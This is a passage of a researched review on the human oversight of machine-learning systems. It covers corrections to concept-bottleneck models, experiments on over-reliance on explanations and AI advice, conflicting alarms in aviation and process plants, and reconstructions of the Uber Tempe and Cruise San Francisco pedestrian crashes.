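The first lesion model violates sufficiency because a correction erases the size, but the second meets both conditions. If the second model's network wrongly outputs 0.3 for the asymmetry of the large malignant lesion, the score is 0.1 and the model misses the cancer. Setting asymmetry to 1 raises the score to 0.8 and corrects the decision.

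Critics also object that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that they rarely give a testable definition of interpretability, and that his leaky model scores normally on the usual measures. It detected the concepts almost as well as the independent model. For each species, the two models' label predictors shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, and a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent one.

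This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts in a similar way, but it isn't enough for an auditor. Anyone can recompute the independent model's decision from 22 named numbers, while the leaky model's decision also depends on 500 unnamed ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. That is true of why the bird belongs to its species, but an auditor more often asks why the model gave its answer, and the 22 numbers determine the independent model's answer.

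He acknowledges that leakage can be harmful. With only 22 of the 112 concepts, several leaky designs stopped responding to corrections, though all of them responded with the full list. In a test on animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, he applied the penalty to models in which a correction overwrites the leaked information. These models started out more accurate than the independent model but lost some accuracy as he corrected them.

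Reducing leakage doesn't have to lower accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues trained models with a penalty on the information that passes from the image into the concepts. On CUB, the jointly trained model's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 72.7 percent, and they report less leakage and more predictable corrections. But an ordinary network without concepts reached 91.9 percent, so most of the accuracy gap remained.

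### Correcting only some of the concepts

The penalty in this defence covers the case where a person corrects every concept, but someone faced with 50 concepts will probably check only three or four. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examine what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts.

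They first prove that the two conditions do not prevent harm. To adapt their construction to lesions, suppose the correct risk score is asymmetry + 3 × size, where each is 0 or 1, and the unnamed value records only whether the two are equal. A small asymmetric lesion should score 1. The network misses the asymmetry, so it takes both to be 0 and records "equal". The label predictor then computes a score of 0, which is too low by 1. When a doctor corrects asymmetry to 1, the unnamed value is still "equal", so the label predictor infers that size is also 1 and gives a score of 4, which is too high by 3.

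Verghese and colleagues can make the average harm as large as they like by increasing the weight on size and making the network's mistakes rarer. Localisation still holds exactly, and sufficiency holds as closely as they like. The proof does not refute all of the defence. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that conditions on the concept values alone can't ensure useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on the label predictor. He hoped that training would favour simple label predictors, which would use size directly instead of computing it from a comparison.

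To see what trained models do, they drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts from CUB's 312. For each list they trained three models: one without any penalty, one with the penalty for errors after full correction, and one with a further penalty described below. They then set the concepts to their true values one at a time, in 512 random orders.

Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error of the models without a penalty. With the first penalty, the average error was no longer higher after all 50 corrections, but in 91.2 percent of the correction orders it rose above the uncorrected level at some point before then.

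That percentage makes the harm sound worse than it was, because it counts any rise in error above 0.00000001. The error is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. At the worst point, it had risen by an average of 0.0054 across 2,374 test images, which would reduce a probability of 70 percent for the right species to 69.6 percent. That average could hide a few large errors among many small improvements, and those few would matter most in a safety-critical system. The measure also doesn't count how many right decisions became wrong.

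The further penalty applies during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. It affects the unnamed values and the label predictor, but not the concept predictions. With both penalties, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 percent, and the average worst rise fell to 0.0004. All three versions of the model identified about 78 percent of the birds before correction, so the penalties caused almost no loss of accuracy.

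Harm was greater when the list left out more of what distinguishes the species. The same pattern appeared in artificial data with five named concepts, where every possible order of correction could be tested. Partial correction can do harm even when the list is complete, because it creates combinations that never occurred in training. If someone sets "black wing" to 1 and leaves "brown wing" at 0.8, the label predictor receives a combination unlike any it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga avoided this conflict in his tests by correcting all the wing colours together, whereas Verghese and colleagues corrected one value at a time. A designer can copy Espinosa Zarlenga's procedure by having the doctor choose one colour from a menu and the software set the rest to 0.

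### When new images differ from the training images

Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that leakage may badly weaken corrections when a model is given images unlike those it was trained on. He cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, but leaves the problem out of his defence.

The two lesion models show how this can happen. Suppose a clinic buys a camera that takes pictures from closer up, so small lesions look large. The table gives the scores for the small benign lesion. The second model's network outputs 0.9 for the lesion's asymmetry.

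| Camera and correction | Size hidden in the asymmetry value | Size in a separate unnamed value |
|---|---|---|
| Old camera, no correction | −0.4, benign | −0.5, benign |
| Old camera, asymmetry set to 1 | 1.2, malignant | −0.4, benign |
| New camera, no correction | 0.8, malignant | 0.7, malignant |
| New camera, asymmetry set to 1 | 1.2, malignant | 0.8, malignant |

In the second model, the doctor's correction leaves the size information unchanged. That information is wrong with the new camera, and the doctor can't correct it because it has no name. If size were a named concept, the doctor could set it to 0 and the score would return to −0.4.

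Leakage is therefore tolerable when the extra information is stored outside the values that people overwrite, the label predictor has been trained on partly corrected concepts, and the images in use resemble those in training. The critics are right about ordinary joint training with a short concept list, where accurate corrections can remove most of the information the model relies on. They are also right about cases where someone must be able to reproduce the decision, because unnamed values prevent that even if every correction helps.

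Two newer designs try to limit the damage from unnamed values. Kalampalikis and colleagues let the designer specify which concepts may influence which classes, and put everything else into a side channel that is switched off at random during training. Their model scored 92.4 percent on the clothing pictures and improved when they corrected its concepts. An operator can also switch off the side channel in use, so that the decision depends only on the named concepts. Without random switching during training, the label predictor may rely so heavily on the side channel that a doctor's correction to a concept would change the displayed value but not the decision.

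*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that updates its unnamed values whenever someone corrects a concept, using correlations learned in training. The paper reports that, with shortened concept lists, the model is more accurate than competing designs and corrections still work. If large lesions are usually asymmetric, confirming that a lesion is asymmetric will raise the model's estimate of its size. This is sensible for most lesions, but it moves the estimate in the wrong direction for a small asymmetric one.

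### A simulated corrector who is always right

Almost all of these experiments simulate the person making corrections. A program copies the true concept values from the dataset, so it never misjudges a lesion or clicks on the wrong box. The program also picks concepts at random, whereas a doctor would look first at those that seem wrong or important. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that their training and tests don't reflect how people would choose. With real choices, harm could be more or less common than in their study. The images show birds, animals, clothes and faces, and none of the decisions is safety-critical.

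Even the true values are sometimes doubtful. Espinosa Zarlenga describes many of the 312 labels in CUB as noisy, and another of his datasets has a label for whether a scene is "moist". Two careful people could disagree about that, which would leave the right correction unclear.

A model that closely follows a person's corrections will follow the mistaken ones too. In the second lesion model, the large malignant lesion scores 0.8. If a doctor overlooks the asymmetry and sets it to 0, the score falls to −0.2 and the model classifies the cancer as benign. Overwriting every concept therefore makes sense only if the person is more accurate than the network. The network in the clothing experiment got 3.3 percent of its concepts wrong, so a person who reviewed all of them and got 5 percent wrong would leave more errors than before. Someone who changed only the values that looked clearly wrong could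 still improve the result if more than half of those changes were right.

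## Experiments with people who supervise or use such systems

In the correction experiments, a program that was always right stood in for the person. Real people overlook things, trust bad advice and run out of time. Researchers have tested how well people catch a model's mistakes when they can see how it works, when it gives reasons, and when a second system contradicts it. The results don't support the common assumption that a more readable system helps its operator catch errors.

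### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The formula was a simple sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. All participants saw all eight facts and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

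The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of the four versions or to no model at all. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for an apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary and the next two were odd, including one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced that apartment far too high because its formula does not account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can sensibly have.

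People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model, although everyone would have done better by copying it. Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistake on the three-bathroom apartment. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see one.

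The effect was modest. Calculated from the reported test statistics, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.3 in a repetition with lower prices, and slightly more in the fourth. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without the formula would correct the price more than a randomly chosen person with it about 55 to 60% of the time.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates of all the apartments before they heard about any model. The formula then made no detectable difference. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than the others did, and again the formula made no clear difference. For the more extreme of the two odd apartments, the gap was about half as large as before and could be due to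 chance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. People who could predict the model's output well may also have anchored on its inflated price. In a pilot study, people who had learned the two-fact formula gave estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction. A supervisor who reasons like the model will tend to make the same mistakes.

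The formula still helped the researchers, who found the bathroom problem by reading it and chose the odd apartments accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor who has time can use a readable model in this way, but an operator who has to judge one case after another may be better off looking at the case itself.

The participants were laypeople paid a dollar or two, and the task involved apartment prices, which pose no safety risk. Trained operators might learn to use a formula while still paying attention to the details of each case. The warning message was also better than most real ones because the researchers wrote it by hand and it was always right, whereas a learned detector would miss some unusual cases.

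### Giving reasons for a black box's advice

Many medical systems leave the model opaque and add an explanation, such as a coloured overlay showing which parts of an X-ray influenced the result. The overlay is meant to help a doctor notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. It doesn't make the model interpretable, because nobody can recompute the diagnosis from it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran an experiment with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73.0 percent of the time. Each clinician then saw three cases with a standard AI model and three with a systematically biased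 one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also got explanations.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial found no reliable benefit, but it can't rule out that explanations undo more than half of the damage. The explanations should have made the problem easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the overlays highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

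A smaller study found equally little benefit with an ordinary model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the model's prediction. It was 88.5 percent when they also saw an overlay, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

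Explanations can also persuade people of a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation supporting the model's answer reduced the share who kept their own answer from 92 to 35 percent.

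If the citations caused these changes, they added 43 correct answers per 100 cases where the model corrected the physician and removed 57 per 100 cases where it contradicted a correct physician. They would then increase correct answers overall only where the first kind of case is at least 1.33 times as common as the second. Causation is uncertain, though, because the participants themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it.

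How often people accept wrong advice varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

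A trial with a working model had a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the model was wrong in 120 of them. Twelve readings met the trial's definition of harm from adopting the model's error, while 477 went from wrong to right. The difference is partly due to the measure, because the trial counted harm only if the same pathologist had been right without the AI. A real model's errors probably also occur more often in cases that people find hard, where there is less accuracy to lose, whereas Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in cases that most readers could have judged correctly.

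Warnings may not stop people from following incorrect AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays did so even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Explanations may also help people when the AI is wrong. In a study of laypeople reading radiology reports, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, some people who had been wrong switched to the right answer after reading the explanation of a wrong AI prediction, apparently because it made them reconsider the case. Some ethicists also expect opacity itself to cause over-reliance. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* collects arguments that users will defer to a black box as an authority, especially under time pressure. The apartment experiments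 don't support this, since people followed the hidden model no more closely than the visible one, but the participants weren't under time pressure.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies language models that rely too much on software tools, summarises research on people that may reconcile these findings. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can't verify a diagnosis from a coloured patch. A driver who reads "braking because the gap is below 43.3 m" can check the rule, but has to look at the road to check the learned estimate of the gap. Readable rules make it easy to verify the step from concepts to decision, which is usually the reliable step.

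Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, as the third apartment experiment suggested, but it takes time and doesn't guarantee that the person and the system will make better decisions together. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor, a comparison *Trusting the Tool* doesn't make. Doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources in both cases, but doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

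### When two alarms disagree

Participants in these experiments received advice from one source, but a mixed system can give its operator two assessments of the same danger, one from a learned model and one from a rule. Aviation engineers studied such conflicts long before anyone put learned models in cockpits.

In her doctoral thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, Song calls it dissonance when two alerting systems suggest different levels of threat or different actions. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, trace dissonance to two causes. The systems may apply different logic to the same situation, or a sensor error may give them different pictures of it.

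*White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) describes the simplest case, with two alarms. System A sounds when one quantity, such as the time to impact, crosses a threshold, and system B sounds when another, such as the distance, crosses its own. Every situation then falls into one of four regions: neither alarm sounds, only A sounds, only B sounds, or both sound. As a danger grows, one alarm usually sounds before the other, and how fast each quantity changes determines which is first.

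It is often normal for only one alarm to sound. Pilots learn that the enhanced ground proximity warning, which has its own sensor information, should sound before the conventional one. If they hear only the enhanced warning, the systems only appear to conflict, and the conventional warning will probably follow unless the pilots act. The systems do conflict if the conventional warning sounds first because of an error in the terrain database, or if one system raises its threat level while the other lowers it. The conflict is worst when the two call for opposite manoeuvres, as when a controller and an onboard system gave contradictory instructions before the Überlingen collision of 2002.

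To tell the difference, an operator needs to know what triggers each system's alarm, which alarm should sound first, whether the systems share sensors, and which one takes priority. Training can cover all of this when engineers wrote the alarm criteria for both systems.

### A learned predictor and a fixed alarm

Suppose the temperature in a chemical reactor must stay below 120 °C. A fixed alarm sounds at 110 °C. A learned predictor warns when it expects the reactor to reach 120 °C within ten minutes. The operator can open an emergency cooling valve, which stops the temperature rise three minutes later.

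If the temperature rises steadily by r °C a minute, a correct predictor warns at 120 − 10r °C. At 2 °C a minute, it warns at 100 °C, five minutes before the alarm. At 0.5 °C a minute, it warns at 115 °C, ten minutes after the alarm. The order reverses at 1 °C a minute, so an operator who watches the trend can interpret most disagreements between the two.

| Temperature and trend | Predictor | Fixed alarm | What it means |
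|---|---|---|---|
| 102 °C, rising 2 °C a minute | Warns | Silent | Apparent conflict: the alarm is due in 4 minutes |
| 112 °C, rising 0.5 °C a minute | Silent | Sounds | Apparent conflict: the limit is 16 minutes away |
| 112 °C, rising 2 °C a minute | Silent | Sounds | Probably real: 4 minutes remain and the predictor should have warned |
| 95 °C, steady | Warns | Silent | The temperature can't settle it |

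In the last row, the predictor may have picked up a vibration in the cooling pump that preceded earlier failures, or it may be wrong. The operator knows what the warning means but not what caused it. The company bought the predictor for this situation, since anyone can extrapolate a steady rise, but here the operator can't check whether the predictor is right.

Suppose the operator waits for the fixed alarm to confirm the warning. The pump fails after five minutes, and the temperature then rises by 5 degrees a minute. The alarm sounds at minute eight, the operator opens the valve at once, and the cooling takes effect at minute eleven, when the reactor has reached 125 °C. Both systems worked as designed. Waiting for confirmation was reasonable, but in this case it used up the time the operator had to prevent the accident.

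*Dissonance between multiple alerting systems.II. avoidance and mitigation* (2003) presents a method for finding such cases in advance. Engineers work backwards from the disaster to the disagreements that can lead to it. In this example, waiting for the alarm is dangerous whenever the temperature can rise by more than 3.3 degrees a minute, because three minutes of cooling delay then use up the 10 degrees between alarm and limit. The remedy is to change either a threshold or what the operator does. An alarm at 105 °C would keep the peak at 120 °C but would sound more often in normal running. Opening the valve whenever the predictor alone gives a warning would also work but would ruin some batches.

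Sensor errors can be harder to notice when both systems share a thermometer. Suppose the alarm's thermometer reads 6 degrees too low, while the predictor uses a separate, accurate one. If the temperature rises 2 degrees a minute, the alarm sounds eight minutes after the predictor's warning instead of five, and an operator who expects five has a clue that something is wrong. If both systems use the faulty thermometer, the predictor warns at a true 106 °C and the alarm sounds at a true 116 °C, so the gap is the usual five minutes and the timing doesn't reveal the fault.

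Designers can also remove disagreements by linking the two systems, but some pilots oppose this. Starke (2015), an airline captain, argues that harmonised alerts could suppress a warning when one system misses a conflict, and that safety nets protect people only if they work independently. He would rank the alerts by priority instead. The reactor case supports his argument, because the reactor would have reached the same 125 °C if a link had held back the predictor's warning until the alarm confirmed it.

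Independence creates its own hazard when both systems prompt action. *Initial efforts toward identifying aviation alerting system dissonance* (2003) found that in some geometries, a pilot who obeyed a proposed conflict-management system could trigger undesirable advice from the existing collision-avoidance system.

### Pilots who check the alarm

Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, tested what people do when a display and an alarm follow different logic. Twelve people flew simulated approaches beside another aircraft and reported when it turned towards them. Nine had some flying experience, and none was an airline pilot. The automation had no learned component.

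The researchers compared two criteria for an alarm. The first, which people seem to use intuitively, was whether the other aircraft was entering a forbidden strip between the two approach paths. The second was a more complicated prototype from MIT that performed better. The screen showed either criterion or neither, and the automatic alarm used either criterion or stayed off. Each participant flew all nine combinations in four traffic situations.

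When the alarm was off, people's reactions moved towards whichever criterion the screen showed. When the better alarm was on, their reactions were closest to it if the screen showed the same criterion and furthest from it if the screen showed the simple strip. This would be a warning about pairing a sophisticated alarm with an easily readable but inferior rule, but reactions varied too much for the result to be statistically significant. With the strip-based alarm the effect was significant, but showing the contradictory criterion also brought reactions closer to the alarm than showing no criterion. The experiment therefore only partly supports its conclusion that display and alarm should match.

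In the researchers' earlier simulations, pilots departed from the alarm's commands in 40 percent of approaches, and those cases led to more losses of safe separation. In a survey, pilots using the real collision-avoidance system reported deliberately not following its manoeuvre in 24.7 percent of cases. Some could see the other aircraft or had heard its pilot's intentions over the radio, so disobeying wasn't always a mistake.

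Pritchett and Hansman recommend displaying the alarm's thresholds and intermediate results so that pilots can check it quickly. They add that this works only if people can quickly understand the logic, which rules out most neural networks. A designer could display a simplified version of the network's logic, but the operator would see a contradictory display whenever the simplification and the network differed.

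### Knowing which part is in control, and taking over in time

Mode awareness means knowing which part of a system is acting and what it will do next. When a car brakes hard on a road that looks clear, the driver can't tell by feel whether the learned controller or the fallback controller is braking. The driver should let the car brake if the learned controller is slowing for a hazard the driver hasn't noticed, but may need to press the accelerator to avoid being hit from behind if the fallback controller is holding the brakes after a false alarm.

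Much of the thinking on this comes from conventional automation. Kuchar considered aircraft that switch from one alerting system to another during a parallel approach. He warned that the first system might sound an alarm just before handing over to a second that detects no threat. Telling pilots which system is protecting them would help, but it needs another display and adds to their workload. He described these problems as notional, with little data behind them. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023), an introduction to conflicts between people and AI in process plants, also cites earlier work on mode confusion and a field survey of automation surprises in aviation.

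Takeover time is how long a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and regain effective control. Safety depends on how it compares with the time available, which is the warning time minus the delay before an action takes effect. In the reactor example, a correct predictor leaves seven minutes for a decision. The fixed alarm leaves two minutes if the temperature rises by 2 degrees a minute, and none if it rises by 5. The car in the braking example needed 43.3 m to stop. It would need 83.3 m if a driver had to brake and took two seconds to look up and press the pedal. The two seconds are an assumption, and a driver who isn't watching, like the operator in Tempe, would need longer.

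The experiments with conventional alarms measured part of the takeover time. Pritchett and Hansman timed people's reactions and pointed out that checking an alarm causes a delay even when the person ends up obeying it. The medical trials with learned models can't measure takeover time, because the doctor is in control throughout, but they suggest that consulting a model can be slow. *AI Consilium* reports a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A driver or plant operator may not have the few extra minutes that are acceptable in a clinic.

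### No direct test of a mixed system

None of these experiments compares a system that combines a black-box model and readable rules with fully opaque and fully readable versions of the same system. The claim that combining the two makes operators worse at catching errors is therefore an inference from studies of the separate components.

| Experiment | Opaque version | Readable version | Something like a mixture |
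|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Hidden formula | Visible formula | Hidden formula with a warning about odd apartments |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Prediction alone | None | Prediction with an overlay |
| Pritchett and Hansman | Alarm with no criterion shown | Alarm with its own criterion shown | Alarm with a different criterion shown |

Pritchett and Hansman came closest to making the full comparison, but their study had 12 participants and no learned component. Their results favor the claim but don't establish it. The fourth apartment experiment is evidence against it. A hidden formula with a plain-language warning is a crude mixed system, and people who saw the warning corrected the model's errors more than those who didn't. The warning gave them information about the apartment, whereas the visible formula only showed how the model worked. An operator may likewise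 gain more from a rule that flags unusual cases than from one that explains how the system reached its answer.

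## Two robotaxi and test-car accidents, and one without AI

No experiment has compared a mixed system with simpler versions of itself, but investigators have been able to reconstruct some accidents involving mixed systems to a fraction of a second. In Tempe, Arizona, and in San Francisco, self-driving cars hit pedestrians, and readable rules made the outcome worse by acting on wrong output from perception software. Near Überlingen in southern Germany, two aircraft collided after a rule-based warning system and a human air traffic controller gave opposite instructions. That accident involved no learned component, so it helps show how much of the danger depends on opacity.

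### Tempe: how the car misread a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from data the car recorded.

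| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
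| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time, then slowed a little as it approached a planned right turn. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, so the software registered an emergency, but it then withheld braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, an alarm sounded as the car began a plan to slow down gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

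Two rules produced most of these predictions. Whenever the class changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate her speed and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the class stayed the same from one measurement to the next, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Neither rule allowed for someone walking across the road, although she was moving sideways at roughly 1.6 m/s, as estimated from the lane widths.

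The software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

### Why the rules were there

Discarding the history makes some sense if a change of class means that the sensors have picked up a different object, because the old positions would then give the wrong speed. That is a guess at Uber's reasoning. The other assumptions are easier to explain, since most vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes and the software had no basis for guessing where an unknown object was heading.

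Uber said it added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during this time, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun.

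After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. The engineers had recognised a possible interaction hazard and avoided it by disabling one of the systems, which also removed a safeguard.

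The operator had to deal with any emergency that the car could not handle within its braking limits. In autumn 2017 Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, after a tablet computer made it easier to record events during a drive. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

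### What would have prevented the crash

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. The table compares having an attentive operator with other changes. The last three rows are rough calculations that use the recorded speeds and assume the brakes respond at once. Based on those speeds, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision and about 22 m from it 1.2 seconds before.

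| What changes | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | No collision, or a slower one | Finding of the NTSB |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | No collision in 17 of 20 variants, and impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo's simulation |
| The car predicts the crossing 2.6 s before impact and brakes within Uber's limits | It stops about 8 m short | Calculation |
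| The car brakes at 1.2 s, without the delay | Impact at about 35 mph | Calculation |
| The same, but braking builds up at 20 m/s³ | Impact at about 23 mph | Calculation |

Removing the delay alone would have helped little. The car could increase its braking at no more than 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. The wrong predictions did more harm because they continued until ordinary braking was no longer enough.

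Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the company had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a motorised dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

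Uber changed most of these arrangements before it resumed testing in December 2018. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on jerk (how quickly deceleration can increase) to 20 m/s³. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo on which system has priority when both command braking. It also put a second person back in the car.

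In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. That is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, the top speed before the crash.

### Was Tempe an interaction hazard?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of operators, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also established how the software's rules worked and found that the car had reported no sensor or system failure.

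Interpreting the crash as an interaction hazard goes beyond these findings, but it fits two parts of the sequence well. An unstable classification need not be dangerous if the planner allows for it, but in this car each change of classification erased information that could have revealed the woman's movement. The delay was meant to give the operator time to respond, but the car didn't alert her that it was delaying its own response. In the terms of the Simplex proof, the operator was the fallback controller, and nothing in the design ensured that she was ready to take over.

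Two other failures in the sequence have simpler explanations than interaction. The software's specification did not account for jaywalking, although Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operator also broke a company rule against using a phone.

The NTSB doesn't describe any component of Uber's perception or planning software as learned, and it mentions machine learning only as a general feature of automated-driving development. The object classifier was probably a learned model, since that was common practice by 2018. The rules that discarded positions and delayed braking are documented in enough detail to follow step by step.

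### San Francisco: a pull-over after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a pedestrian signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She was injured but survived, according to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024).

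Cruise (2024) released reports from two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent's report was redacted before publication.

According to Exponent, the woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Only braking that began at that moment could have avoided contact completely. The car sent its first braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

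The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. A rule determined this response from the kind of object involved, the place of impact and the estimated severity. The software registered a side collision, so the car began to pull over into the outermost lane, a response Cruise had designed to get cars out of traffic after a collision. For a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

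The software inferred the point of impact from the last position at which it had tracked the woman. She was lying so close to the car that its lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

The second error was a wrong label on the digital map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the pull-over rule should have let it stay there, but because of the label, the software didn't recognise the spot as an acceptable place to stop. Correcting either the impact location or the map would probably have kept the car still.

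The car reached 7.7 mph while it dragged the woman. Her body resisted its movement, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) cites a passage in the Quinn Emanuel report saying that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software did not recognise that somebody was under the car, and a rule for mechanical trouble limited the harm by chance.

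As in Tempe, the software had trouble keeping a stable classification of the pedestrian. This time the problem didn't affect the response after the collision, because Cruise's rule treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. But the response still depended on the software getting the location right.

### What was learned, and who called it a defect

Exponent describes the component that predicts how other road users will move as a deep learning model. The published version hides how the perception software works, so it is unknown whether a learned model produced the wrong position. The car chooses its response to a collision by a rule, in the sense that set inputs lead to set manoeuvres, but the published version hides the complete rule from outsiders.

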